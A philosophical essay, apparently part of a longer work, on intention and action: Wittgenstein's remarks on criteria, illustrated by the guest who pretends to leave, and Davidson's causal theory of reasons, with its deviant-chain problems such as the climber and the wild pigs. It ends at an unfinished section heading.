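Very short intentions give the best support to the objection that customs are only the background, and that the intention itself happens in a person at a certain time. In §638 someone says "For a moment I was going to deceive him", because he had briefly meant to pretend he was unwell. When he tries to recall that moment, he finds very little, perhaps a glance and the beginning of an excuse. Wittgenstein compares such memories to a snapshot in which we can make out a hand, a hat and part of a face while the rest is dark, though we seem to know exactly what the whole picture shows (§635).

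Wittgenstein's examples suggest that an intention is not a hidden sentence or feeling. Someone can silently say "Now I'll deceive him" without being serious. Wittgenstein imagines that a particular tickle accompanied every one of his intentions, and asks what right he would have to call the tickle the intention (§646). Elsewhere he describes a man in a discussion who opens his mouth and draws a breath, then lets it out because he has decided not to object (§591). Everyone can see that he wanted to speak. But a man about to have his chest examined might open his mouth and breathe in the same way, with the same sensations, and not want to say anything.

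It seems, then, that anything that happens in the moment could also happen without the intention. The evidence for the brief plan to deceive looks too thin only because we have left out the history, such as an unwelcome invitation and years of making and hearing excuses.

The same is true of shame (§644). Suppose a man visits his sick aunt and is kind to her because he hopes to inherit her house. Later he says he is ashamed of his intention, not of what he did. It would be odd for him to be ashamed of a feeling that lasted half a second. Wittgenstein asks whether the intention didn't also lie in what the man did, and says that the whole history of the incident justifies the shame.

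These examples refute the idea that an event is an intention simply because of what it is like in itself. They are weaker against the idea that an event in a person can be an intention because of its surroundings, as Wittgenstein's own comparison with a coronation shows (§584). Placing a crown on someone's head is a coronation only where there are kings and crowns matter; elsewhere it might be a joke. But where the surroundings are right, the coronation takes place in the cathedral at noon, even though it depends on the country's history. Someone who thinks intentions are states of people can likewise say that a state is in the person but is an intention only because of its surroundings.

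### The cat and the bird

In §647 Wittgenstein asks what the natural expression of an intention is and tells us to look at a cat stalking a bird or an animal trying to escape. The cat has no language and belongs to no institution. It crouches, creeps forward, stops when the bird looks up and creeps forward again, and we see straight away what it is after. So §337 can't mean that every intention needs human customs, and §580 can't mean that the outward criteria must include words.

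Without a language, however, the cat can have only some intentions. We say that a dog is afraid its master will beat it, but not that it is afraid he will beat it tomorrow (§650). Presumably no cat intends to catch a bird next week, since nothing it does now could make that the right description. People can have such intentions because they have words for them, and on Wittgenstein's account they learn these words as additions to behaviour they partly share with animals. A toddler stretches towards a biscuit long before she can say that she is going to get one.

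Anscombe thought Wittgenstein was mistaken here. She agreed that animals have intentions but denied that they express them, and said in *Intention* that we might as well call a car's stalling the expression of its being about to stop. She held that expressing an intention, unlike expressing an emotion, always takes words or signs with a conventional meaning. She has a point, since the cat isn't telling anyone anything and does better if the bird doesn't notice. But the stalling car isn't a good comparison, because the cat adjusts its movements to the bird, while the car doesn't adjust what it does in order to stop. Whatever we call the cat's stalking, we go by it when we say that the cat means to catch the bird.

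### Why we tell people our intentions

A person can tell others what she intends, even when nothing came of it. Wittgenstein asks why anyone would want to (§§656–659). The visitor who has already told a friend what he did at his aunt's house might add that he was hoping for the inheritance. Wittgenstein says he would add this to tell his friend something about himself that goes beyond what happened then, not to report another event that was going on at the time. The friend may trust him less, or think better of him for admitting it.

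Wittgenstein adds that such a person doesn't speak from observation of himself. McGinn concludes that when people tell us their further intentions, there is no difference between speaking truthfully and speaking truly. Whether we accept what they say depends on whether we trust them and on how well it fits the other evidence. The second condition makes her conclusion seem too strong. The visitor might sincerely say that he only wanted to comfort his aunt, while everyone else noticed him measuring the rooms. Wittgenstein himself allows that someone can wonder whether he really loves a woman or is only pretending to himself that he does (§587).

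### The guest who only pretends to leave

Now suppose the dinner guest has no intention of leaving. He fetches his coat and says "I'm leaving" because he wants his host to apologize. When the host says nothing, the guest stops at the door, complains about the rain and sits down again. Everything the host saw up to that point could have been part of a real departure. Were the criteria for intending to leave met?

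Norman Malcolm, whose 1954 review of the *Investigations* started the debate, held that in normal circumstances a criterion settles the matter. Rogers Albritton's 1959 paper belongs to the same early approach. On this reading, the host made a mistake because the circumstances weren't normal, since a threat to leave may be a tactic in the quarrel when people have just quarrelled. This fits how we usually judge, but it is hard to say what "normal" covers. If it means that nobody is pretending, then the criterion settles the matter only where someone has already ruled out pretence. If it means something we could check beforehand, a skilful pretender can arrange for it, as when a guest who hasn't quarrelled with anyone puts on the same act for a bet.

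Other philosophers gave up the idea that meeting a criterion guarantees the truth of a claim. Gordon Baker, in a 1974 paper, treated criteria as the basis of a new theory of meaning, and on the reading that he and Crispin Wright developed, a criterion gives support that further information can defeat. The coat and the words entitled the host to say that his guest was leaving. The host had to take this back once the guest sat down again, but he had neither misused the word "intend" nor been careless.

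This describes the evening well, but Wright (1984), in *Second Thoughts about Criteria*, came to doubt whether the notion of a criterion was coherent. Interpreters usually say that recognizing criteria can give us knowledge that is safe from sceptical doubt, that criteria are necessarily good evidence for a claim and so help to fix its meaning, and that later information can always overturn the claim. Wright doubts that the third point is compatible with the first two. Suppose a second guest really is leaving, and the host says he knows it. If the host has access to the fact that makes this knowledge, it is unclear why he should rely on the guest's coat and words instead. If he does not have access to it, his evidence would be the same whether he knew or not, and he needs some reason to trust it.

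A convention of trusting such evidence doesn't justify trusting it. Wright imagines people whose convention is that snowdrops by the end of January justify the claim that March will be dry. Their convention would be little better than a superstition. A defender of criteria may answer that there is no further fact for the evidence to establish, because a claim's meaning consists in the conditions for making it and for withdrawing it. Wright replies that assertion differs from a move in chess. A player can properly advance a bishop while fully expecting to have to retreat it later, but a speaker can't properly assert something while expecting to have to take it back. The host who says "He's leaving" on the evidence of a guest's coat commits himself to the guest's not sitting down again, and a sceptic can still ask why the coat entitles the host to make that commitment.

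John McDowell avoids defeasible criteria. On his view, the first guest only seemed to meet the criteria for intending to leave. According to *McDowell and reason externalism*, he thinks the other readings mistakenly limit the criteria to outward behavior, so that the mind becomes something further that may or may not be there. The host sees the second guest expressing his intention to leave, not just movements that support a guess about it, and he could not see that in someone who was pretending.

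The host can't tell which guest he has. McDowell thinks this matters less than it seems to, because two cases that look alike need not provide the same evidence. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* objects that McDowell relies on two incompatible assumptions. He grants that the genuine case and the deceptive one are indistinguishable, but he also needs a person in the genuine case to have better grounds and to be able to tell that she has them. It is difficult to see how she could then fail to distinguish the cases. Even if McDowell can answer this, his reading doesn't help the host know what to do differently next time.

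Stanley Cavell gives criteria a different role in *The Claim of Reason* (1979), where we use them to determine what a thing is, not whether it exists. The first guest's coat, words and hand on the door make his act a pretence of *leaving*, rather than of falling asleep or going to fetch more wine. The criteria for leaving are therefore present in the pretence, as they must be for anyone to recognize it, but they don't settle whether he really means to go.

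Cavell's reading best explains why pretence is possible at all. It also agrees with Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can't simulate pain, even if trained to howl when nothing hurts, because the necessary surroundings are missing (§250). The guest can pretend to leave only where people do leave and where others may ask them to stay. But the host also wants to know whether to call a taxi, and for that he needs the idea of good but defeasible grounds. The two readings are compatible as long as nobody expects such grounds to refute the sceptic. Wright's question about what justifies our trust in such grounds then remains open, as it does for most of our beliefs about the future.

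### Why interpreters lost interest

For about thirty years, many commentators regarded criteria as the key to what was new in Wittgenstein's later work. Hertzberg reports that their interest faded quickly after the early 1980s. Malcolm mentions criteria only in passing in his 1986 book, and Gordon Baker hardly discusses them in his essays from the 1990s.

Hertzberg's explanation starts with the angina passage in the *Blue Book*, one of the few places where Wittgenstein discusses the word "criterion" itself. Commentators took their understanding of the word from there, then looked in the *Investigations* for a special relation between evidence and what it is evidence for, and argued about how strong it was. But Wittgenstein usually uses the word without explaining it, as if his readers already knew it. In 21 of the 41 remarks, it occurs in a question about what the criterion for something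 is. He often leaves the answer to the reader, and sometimes he hints that there is no criterion or that it varies with the context.

On Hertzberg's reading, criteria are roughly what people would mention if asked "When do we say that?" or "What do you mean by calling it that?" This makes the notion less exciting, and we can no longer hope to answer the sceptic with it, but we also don't need to decide once and for all what a criterion guarantees. If we ask the host when he would say that a guest was only pretending to leave, he may mention that the man kept looking round to see whether anyone was following, or that he had left his car keys on the table, while another host might mention that this guest does it every Christmas.

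## Davidson on acting for a reason

A host who sees a dinner guest fetch his coat and call a taxi has good grounds for saying that the guest means to leave, but may still wonder why. Suppose the guest is leaving because he wants to catch the last train. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson asks how that want is related to his leaving. Davidson (2001) reprinted the essay almost unchanged in *Essays on Actions and Events*, alongside later essays that correct it, and admits in the introduction that the essays don't all agree.

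### What a primary reason contains

Davidson calls an explanation that gives the agent's own reason a "rationalization". He doesn't mean an excuse made up afterwards. Such an explanation has to tell us what the agent saw in the action. It isn't enough to hear that leaving appealed to the guest, because we want to know what about it appealed to him. So Davidson says that anyone who acts for a reason has a pro attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that his action is of that kind. The attitude and the belief together make up his primary reason. The guest wants to do something that will get him home tonight, and he believes that leaving now will.

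"Pro attitude" is a broad term that includes sudden whims, moral views, economic prejudices, a sense of duty and lifelong traits such as a love of children. A person can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking it worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has always had a yen to drink a can of paint but doesn't think it a good idea, even when he gives in.

The essay defends two theses:

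- We understand how a reason explains an action if, and only if, we can see at least roughly what the primary reason was.
- The primary reason for an action is its cause.

People usually don't need to mention both a belief and an attitude when they give a reason, so the fact that they rarely do doesn't count against the first thesis. A sailor who says he is easing the jib because he thinks this will stop the mainsail from backing doesn't have to add that he wants to stop it. If a man leaves a cocktail party because of claustrophobia, we can infer the rest, since people want to get away from what they fear. Even "for no reason" fits the thesis if it means that the person had no reason beyond wanting to do what he did.

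A reason includes a belief as well as an attitude because the attitude is general. Someone who wants to turn on a light could do it with many different movements, and his belief connects the want with the movement he makes.

A primary reason also shows that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for the action. This is a weak kind of justification. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson mentions a man who starts a war to end all wars. His belief that the war will do this is false, but it still explains why he starts it.

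The second thesis raises the question of how a belief or a desire could cause anything, since both are states and we usually think of causes as events. Davidson replies that we often name states as causes, as when we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, though he grants that some event must also have set off the collapse. When a driver raises his arm to signal, the triggering event is his noticing that the turn is coming up. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, finds Davidson equivocal here, because elsewhere in the essay he writes as if reasons were events themselves. On either version, he doesn't need the inner push that Wittgenstein looked for and couldn't find, since noticing a turn need not feel like anything.

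### One flick of the switch

Davidson's man flips a switch, turns on the light, lights up the room and alerts a burglar, and these are four descriptions of one action. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but this reason explains his action only under some descriptions. If it explained the action under every description, it would also be his reason for alerting the burglar, and he had no reason for doing that because he didn't know the burglar was there.

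Davidson therefore defines a primary reason for an action relative to a description of it. The reason consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property, and a belief that the action, *under that description*, has the property. Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that the belief must therefore be about the action as described. Suppose the man wants to light up the room and believes that turning on the light will do it. This explains why he turns on the light, but explaining why he flips the switch requires a belief about flipping the switch. The definition restricts the pro attitude much less. He could flip the switch because he wants to see, to waste electricity or to stretch his arm.

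The same test determines whether he lights up the room intentionally. Most people who turn on a light want to light up the room and know that they are doing so. But an electrician testing a bulb at noon may have no interest in lighting up the room.

### Three ways to spill coffee

The man alerted the burglar, but not intentionally. In "Agency" (1971) Davidson asks what makes an event a person's action, and compares three ways of spilling coffee. In the first, someone tips out his coffee on purpose. In the second, he tips out his cup on purpose but thinks it contains tea. In the third, somebody else jiggles his hand. He spills the coffee in all three cases, but the spilling is his action only in the first two.

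Suppose a man intentionally spills what is in his cup, thinking it is tea, when it is actually coffee. He doesn't spill coffee intentionally, but his spilling the coffee is the same event as his spilling what is in the cup. If someone jiggles his hand instead, the spill isn't intentional under any description. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if there is some description under which he did it intentionally. Hamlet is therefore the agent when he kills Polonius, though he only means to kill the man behind the curtain.

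The test also explains why some mistakes are actions. Nobody can misread a sign intentionally, since misreading it means failing to do what one was trying to do. But a person who misreads a sign is still reading it, and does that intentionally.

Davidson then asks how far an action extends. A queen moves her hand so as to pour poison into the king's ear, and the poison kills him. Davidson argues that her killing him was the same action as her moving her hand, not a second, longer one. Moving her hand was doing something that caused the king's death, and doing that was killing him. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, though the poison has yet to take effect. We can expand or contract the description like an accordion by including more or fewer of the results, but it still describes the same action.

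He sums this up in a famous sentence: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In a 1979 note, he called the sentence misleading out of context. He accepts that people build dams and murder one another, and he thinks that when they do, they move their bodies in ways that have those results.

One difficulty is timing. If the queen acts on Monday and the king dies on Thursday, she seems to have killed him on Monday, while he was still alive. Davidson later gave up his first answer about when such a killing happens, but he continued to regard the killing and the deed that caused the death as one event. Alvarez raises another difficulty. A politician can bring down a government intentionally and for a reason by abstaining in a vote, without moving at all. Davidson had asked readers to interpret "movement" broadly enough to include standing fast, and even deciding and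 computing. But the term is not very informative if it also covers sitting still during a vote.

The test seems sound, but it uses the idea of doing something intentionally, so it can't explain that idea. Davidson says this at the end of "Agency".

### Intending to build a squirrel house

In 1963 Davidson had hoped to manage without intentions as separate states. On this view, when we say that James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, we describe his going to church more fully, in a way that tells us something about his reason. The words "the intention" don't name anything in James.

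This account doesn't work for someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything towards building it, because there is no action to describe more fully. Davidson calls this "pure intending", and in "Intending" he concludes that it must be a distinct state. He thinks the same state is also present when people act. While someone is writing the "a" of "action", he already intends to write the "c", and his attitude to the rest of the word is hardly different from the one he had before he picked up the pen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nearly everyone who has worked on the subject since has accepted such a state.

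Davidson denies that this state is a belief that one will do the thing. Paul Grice argued that, strictly speaking, a man can't intend to go to a concert on Tuesday unless he is sure he will go. If the police may lock him up that afternoon, he should say only that he hopes to go. Davidson thinks the man can properly say he intends to go but may not be there. Someone pressing hard to make ten carbon copies may likewise intend to make them while doubting that he is succeeding. A better argument is that we have different reasons for intending to do something and for believing we will do it. A sailor intends to reef the mainsail because a squall is coming and he doesn't want to capsize. That is a good reason to reef the sail, but by itself it is no evidence that he will.

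Intending also differs from wanting. In Davidson's example, he can want to go to London next week without intending to, because the trip would interfere with things he wants more. He argues that a want corresponds to a weaker kind of judgement, such as that eating something is desirable *in so far as* it is sweet, and he calls such judgements prima facie. Suppose instead that wanting something sweet meant holding that *every* act of eating something sweet is desirable, and that wanting to avoid poison meant holding that every act of eating something poisonous is undesirable. Anyone with both wants would then have to judge that eating a poisoned sweet was both desirable and undesirable.

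A person can hold many of these judgements at once and do nothing. To act, she must also judge that the action is desirable, without any "in so far as". Davidson calls this an all-out or unconditional judgement. He holds that an intention for the future is itself an all-out judgement about one's own action, made in light of what one expects to happen. Someone who intends to eat a hearty breakfast tomorrow expects to be hungry, but his intention isn't conditional on his being hungry.

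In "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1969), Davidson argued that even if reasons are causes, an agent need not act on the reason he thinks best, because another reason may have more causal force. A man can think that, everything considered, he ought not to have another cigarette, and light one anyway. He has a reason for smoking it, but no reason for acting on that reason instead of his better one.

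### Choosing between two equally good holidays

Bratman (2009), in *Davidson's Theory of Intention*, finds two serious difficulties in this account and traces both to an overly limited view of what intentions and plans do in practical reasoning. Ulatowski (2021), in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, takes up Bratman's question of whether an all-out judgement means that an action is at least as desirable as the alternatives or more desirable than any of them.

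Suppose a woman has one week off and likes two seaside towns equally well. If the judgement means "at least as desirable", she can make it about both towns, and on Davidson's view she would then intend to spend the same week in each. If it means "more desirable", she can make it about neither, so she can't intend to go to either town. But people in her position simply pick one and book a room. Davidson might reply that after picking the northern town she no longer expects to go to the southern one, and that her judgement takes this into account. But she expects this only because she has already formed the intention we wanted to explain.

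"We are planning creatures", Bratman writes in *Two Faces of Intention*, and our plans help guide and coordinate what we do later. Once the woman has chosen a town, she stops comparing towns and starts looking at trains. If she reopened the question every morning, booking anything would be pointless. Davidson compares an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given what one now believes, and says it needn't involve any commitment. That may be true of intending to eat breakfast, but it leaves out the commitment that makes intentions useful to someone who has to book a train.

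Bratman's objection seems right, but it counts against Davidson's view of what an intention is, not against the claim that mental states cause actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theory in which a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes the movement. David Velleman called this version "the standard story of action". A defender of it can accept everything Bratman says about plans.

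### The climber and the wild pigs

Adding intentions doesn't remove the main difficulty with the theory, which Davidson himself set out in "Freedom to Act" (1973). In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His pro attitude and matching belief together caused the movement that they would have justified, but he didn't let go intentionally and may never have decided to.

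Davidson credits another case to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone to kill him and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The gunman wanted his victim dead and believed that firing would kill him, and it did. But it is at least doubtful that he killed him intentionally.

The causal chain is deviant in both cases, but at different points. The climber doesn't act at all. The loosening of his hands was not intentional under any description, so by the test in "Agency" he is like the man whose hand someone jiggles, except that his own thoughts cause the movement. The gunman does act. He fires intentionally, and because his shot causes the death, he kills the victim. The only doubt is whether he kills the victim intentionally, given how the death came about. Philosophers call cases like the climber's primary deviance and cases like the gunman's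 secondary deviance.

The case of the pigs looks easier to deal with than that of the climber. David Armstrong suggested that events must at least roughly follow the course the agent had in mind, and the gunman was counting on a bullet, not pigs. Davidson wasn't sure whether this solved the problem, but he thought the difficulty with the climber was insurmountable.

### Four attempts to save the climber case

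One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Alfred Mele, is that forming an intention must be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing in between. This handles the climber as Davidson describes him, since he formed no intention to let go. Suppose instead that he does form the intention, but is so horrified at himself that he loses his grip before he can carry it out. A defender of the proposal will say that the horror came in between. But nerve and muscle signals come between an intention and a movement in every ordinary action too. So the defender has to explain why the signals belong to the action and the horror interrupts it, and it's hard to see how he could do that without already knowing which causal chains are the right ones.

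Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith look instead at how the movement would have varied. If the rope had been stickier, a man letting go on purpose would have opened his hands wider. If he had noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips, he would have dealt with it first. The unnerved climber's hands would have slackened in the same way whatever the rope was like.

This difference is real, and it excludes the climber even when he has formed the intention. But a movement can be sensitive to circumstances without being an action, as when a pupil narrows in bright light and widens in the dark. We could even imagine a climber whose panic gives him a stronger spasm when the rope is stickier. The natural reply is that his movements must vary with what he *thinks he needs to do*. But his panic might vary with that too, and then we would have to say that the thought must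 control the movement in the right way.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that philosophers had focused on what comes before a movement, when what matters is whether the movement is under the person's guidance while it is happening. His example, which Di Nucci quotes, is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and does nothing, but he is ready and able to step in if he has to, so the car moves under his guidance. The climber has no such control over his hands. If he had felt them slipping and let them slip when he could easily have tightened them, we would start to suspect that he had let go on purpose.

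Frankfurt's idea fits the case better than the other proposals, but it leaves two things unexplained. The first is how our guidance of a movement differs from that of bodily mechanisms that correct movements without our having any say. The second is what guidance is. Kieran Setiya suggests that when someone acts, her desire causes the movement and continues to guide it towards what she wants. Guiding must then be more than continuing to cause, because a fear can go on causing a tremble for as long as the tremble lasts.

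Di Nucci thinks we should give up the causal theory and build an account of action on guidance instead. He points out that both of Davidson's cases strike us as they do because someone has lost control, the climber of his hands and the gunman of what happens after his shot. But he grants that this alone doesn't refute the theory, since its defenders may be able to explain control in terms of causes. Even if they can't, guidance would replace only half of Davidson's account, because it doesn't tell us why a person acted. A climber in full control of his hands might let go to save himself, or because he has hated the other man for years.

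The last proposal, from Mele and Paul Moser, is that what happens must match the agent's plan. It works best for the case of the pigs, but it can't require a perfect match. If the gunman aims at the heart and hits the head, most of us will say that he killed his victim intentionally. Mele and Moser therefore require only that the events not diverge "significantly" from what the agent's evidence led him to expect.

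The plan helps much less with the climber. If he had planned to loosen his grip and let the other man fall, what happened matched his plan. We could say that he planned to loosen it *himself*, but then the plan already contains the idea of an action. Mele and Moser begin their definition by requiring that what the person does is an action, so they take for granted what the climber lacks. Their definition also uses "suitably" five times, requiring, for example, that the agent be suitably guided by a plan and have suitably reliable control. "Suitably" serves the same purpose there as "in the right way" does in Davidson.

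### Why Davidson gave up on a definition

Speaks (2004) points out in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that Davidson gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally in the 1963 essay. Davidson expected the rest to follow, and in a footnote he looked forward to a full statement. Ten years later he wrote that he "despair[ed] of spelling out" how attitudes must cause an action if they are to rationalize it. In "Intending" he calls his formula, on which attitudes and beliefs must cause the action in the right way, "incomplete and unsatisfactory".

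The repairs available to Davidson in 1973 had failed, but he also had a more general reason for giving up on ruling out the wrong causal chains. If we could state every condition that rules them out, we would no longer need the word "cause". We could say that whenever these conditions hold, a person intentionally does such-and-such, and that would be a law for predicting what people do. Davidson thought a serious law of this kind would have to describe the conditions in physical or at least behavioural terms. He also held, as part of his anomalous monism, that no strict law connects such terms with beliefs and desires. So we say "because she wanted to" partly because we don't know the detailed conditions, which would not be described in terms of wanting.

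Speaks mentions a more modest response, which compares action with perception. To see a vase, you must have an experience that the vase causes in the right way, and we can leave it to scientists to find out what that way is. Some recent philosophers have looked to research on attention and motor control for the corresponding facts about action. But Speaks notes that this may leave Davidson's "because" as unexplained as the one he complained about in his opponents. It also isn't obvious that scientists could pick out the right way without first knowing which movements are actions.

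Others think the search was hopeless from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Anscombe, Candace Vogler, Lilian O'Brien and several others among those who doubt there can be a solution. The climber example suggests one argument for this. A causal theorist starts with a state of mind and a movement, each of which could exist without the other, and then says how they must be connected. However much he adds, he is still describing separate things, and we can imagine them being connected by accident. To exclude every accident, he has to say that the movement is the agent carrying out her intention, which is what he was supposed to explain. On this view, we can't analyse an intentional action as a movement plus something else, just as we can't analyse red as colour plus something else.

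This argument is persuasive against the definitions philosophers have tried, but it doesn't prove that none could succeed. Someone may yet describe the connection in enough detail to rule out every accident. Rival theories may be no better off, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they face problems parallel to deviant chains. And even if the critics are right that action can't be defined in simpler terms, it doesn't follow that actions have no mental causes. Seeing has no generally accepted definition either, but a person sees a vase only if it affects him.

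The climber and the gunman both have a reason that causes the right result, but something else is missing, so they are counterexamples to the claim that such a cause is sufficient. A counterexample to the claim that it is necessary would be someone who acted on a reason that played no part in causing what she did. Suppose the climber's fingers had frozen and given way while he was still making up his mind. He wanted to be rid of the weight, knew how to do it, and was soon rid of it, but nobody would say he let go in order to save himself. So Davidson can still hold that people act on a primary reason only if it is among the causes of what they do, though he can't define acting on a reason as doing whatever that reason causes.

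## Whether reasons are causes

On Davidson's view, the climber whose fingers merely froze did not let go for a reason, because his reason did not help cause what happened. Many philosophers of the 1950s thought this view confused two kinds of explanation. Davidson notes in the introduction to his collected essays that Wittgenstein had made one of their main arguments, briefly but influentially, in the *Blue and Brown Books*, which circulated from the mid-1930s.

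### Two senses of "why"

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein imagines pointing to a piece of paper, telling someone "this colour I call 'red'", and later ordering him to paint a red patch. Asked why he painted just this colour, the man gives a reason if he holds up the sample and shows that his patch matches it. He gives a cause if he says that someone once showed him this colour while saying "red", and that the colour has come to mind ever since when he hears the word.

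For Wittgenstein, giving a reason means showing a way that leads to the action, and he compares it to giving the calculation by which one arrived at a result. If the painter picked up the sample and copied it, he can give his reason by describing those steps. But he may also have painted the patch without thinking and held up the sample only afterwards to justify it.

A statement of cause, on the other hand, is a hypothesis. It is well founded if a number of experiences agree in showing that the action regularly follows certain conditions. The painter's story about his training is such a hypothesis, since he could conceivably have understood the word without any training. He needs no such experiences to give his reason. Wittgenstein says that we can only conjecture the cause but we know the motive, and he calls this a grammatical statement, that is, a statement about how we use the words.

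Wittgenstein thinks we confuse reasons with causes because we use "why?" to ask for both, and because reasons come to an end. A painter who matches a patch to a sample can cite the sample as his reason, but if someone keeps asking why, he will run out of reasons and probably mention a cause. This can lead us to think of a motive as a special sort of cause, "seen from the inside".

In *Acting for a Reason*, Browne (2018) sets out the argument that readers usually find in this passage: we know causes only through repeated experience, but we know our own reasons without it, so our reasons are not causes. Browne thinks the first premise is false. Suppose a painter remembers the colour chartreuse by picturing a bottle of the green liqueur. If he says he painted this shade because he recalled the bottle, he seems to be stating a cause, yet it would be odd to ask him how he knows. Anscombe called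 such things "mental causes", meaning what someone would mention if asked what he had seen, heard, felt or thought that led to his action.

Another weakness of the argument is that whether someone needs evidence depends on who she is as well as on what she knows. A dinner guest knows without evidence that she wants to leave, while her host has to infer it from her glances at the clock, yet both know about the same want. So even if nobody could discover a cause without evidence, it wouldn't follow that her want isn't a cause.

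Browne reads Wittgenstein as diagnosing the picture of a motive as a cause we observe inwardly, and doubts that he was trying to prove that reasons are not causes. This reading fits §632 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein leaves open whether a decision causes an action. He also discusses "I am frightened, because he looks so threatening", which looks like recognizing a cause without repeated experiments. Anscombe, too, allowed that a standing intention never to talk to the press can *make* someone turn a reporter away. But some of Wittgenstein's followers wanted to show that reasons could not be causes, and they needed a better argument.

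### The driver's signal

In *Free Action*, Melden argues that an intention can't cause the intended action. When a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, we can't say what he intends without mentioning signalling, and he wouldn't be signalling intentionally if he didn't intend to signal. A cause, however, must be "logically distinct from the alleged effect". We can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion it sets off, and we learn only from experience that one leads to the other. The driver's intention is not independent of his action in this way. *Reviving the Logical Connection Argument* gives the general form: wants and actions are logically related, while causes and effects are contingently related, so a want cannot cause an action.

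Davidson replied that connections of meaning hold between descriptions, while causation holds between events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with sunburn. Red shoulders count as sunburnt only if the sun made them red, so "exposure to the sun caused his sunburn" tells us nothing new. But lying in the sun and having red shoulders are two different things, and the first caused the second. If we say only that his shoulders are red, we need some knowledge of the world to say why.

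Davidson also gives a more general argument. If one event caused another, we can describe the first as "the cause of the second". The statement that the cause of the second event caused the second event is then true by its meaning alone. If such a connection in meaning ruled out causation, nothing could cause anything, because we can describe any cause this way. Annette Baier had pointed out similar problems in 1962, a year before Davidson's essay.

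A defender of Melden might say that the connection between wanting and acting doesn't depend only on how we describe them. Saying that sugar dissolved in water because it is soluble explains very little, since "soluble" just means that it dissolves. If "he wants to turn on the light" meant only that he will do whatever he thinks will turn it on, then saying he wanted to would explain just as little about why he flipped the switch. Davidson answers that no single test defines a desire. A man who wants the light on may also show it by complaining about the dark, or by being pleased when someone else gets up to turn it on. So we learn something from hearing that he flipped the switch because he wanted light.

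Davidson's reply seems decisive against the argument as Melden gave it. According to Schumann's *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, von Wright thought a correct statement of the argument would still defeat the causal theory. Any such version would have to show that the want and the action themselves can't be separate, not just that we use one to describe the other. Wittgenstein's remarks about the apple don't show this, since someone can wish for an apple and never get one.

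Melden also feared that if desires caused our movements, we would be helpless victims of what goes on in us. Davidson thought this worry rested on the assumption that every cause needs an agent. On that assumption, if I cause my action, I must first do something to cause it, which starts a regress, and if something else causes it, I seem to be its victim. But some causes have no agents. For example, a change in a driver's beliefs can cause him to raise his arm without anyone, including the driver, using that change to raise it.

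### A haircut and a bottle of cream soda

Showing that reasons could be causes doesn't show that they are. Melden thought we understand the driver's action by seeing its setting. He is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. But all this could be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave to a friend. The setting gives him a reason to raise it, but as Davidson points out, someone can have a good reason for what he does and still do it for a different one.

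In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either desire would make sense of his going, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson's explanation is that Larry's desire for a haircut, together with his belief that he could get one from Gus, caused him to go, and his desire for soda did not. Philosophers now call the demand for an alternative explanation "Davidson's challenge".

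The *Blue Book*'s comparison with a calculation raises the same question. A schoolboy who writes that 12 times 12 is 144 may have multiplied, or may have remembered the answer and be able to multiply if his teacher asks. The calculation justifies his answer in both cases, but he used it to reach the answer only in the first. If he multiplied on paper, the teacher can look at the working. Larry leaves no working, so we need to know what it means to say that he went by way of the haircut.

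Davidson said that, failing a satisfactory alternative, the best argument for a causal answer was that it alone promised to explain the connection between reasons and actions. He didn't claim to have proved that no other answer is possible, so his case gets weaker if someone finds another good one.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* (2004) argues that even the causal answer is incomplete. To explain why Larry acted on one desire rather than the other, the causal theorist has to say that it was stronger, but someone who denies that desires are causes can say the same. This seems to ask too much of Davidson. A pathologist can establish which of two poisons killed a man without knowing why the other didn't, and Davidson can likewise say what it is for one desire to prevail without explaining why it did. Opponents who appeal to strength, however, have to explain what makes a desire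 stronger without mentioning its effects on what people do. The dissertation proposes an account based on how we interpret people, which again depends on what Larry says and does.

### An intention that goes with the action

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, discusses several attempts to meet the challenge. Carl Ginet's is the simplest. When Larry goes to the barber, he intends that by going there he will satisfy his desire for a haircut. He has no such intention about the soda. This accompanying intention makes the haircut his reason, whether or not it causes him to go. (Ginet rejects causes only for free actions and is willing to accept them for others.)

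Ginet's answer separates the two desires and doesn't seem to rely on anything mysterious. But suppose that Larry sets out for the soda and on his way decides to have a haircut too. He might now be going for both, or he might still be going only for the soda and mean to have a haircut once he is there. Ginet can say that Larry intends *by going* to get a haircut only in the first case. The causal theorist will ask what this difference consists of. A natural answer is that in the first case the prospect of a haircut helps keep him walking, so he would be less ready to turn back if he heard that Gus had run out of soda, and this sounds like an effect of the intention.

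Ginet can insist that the difference lies only in what Larry intends, and he need not explain it further. But he then has to accept that Larry could intend by his walk to get a haircut, and that this could be why he is walking, even if the intention had no influence on his legs. Capraru considers a version on which intentions cause actions and we form those intentions "in the light of" our reasons. If that phrase means that reasons cause intentions, then reasons still cause actions, but indirectly.

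### Eating asparagus for one's health

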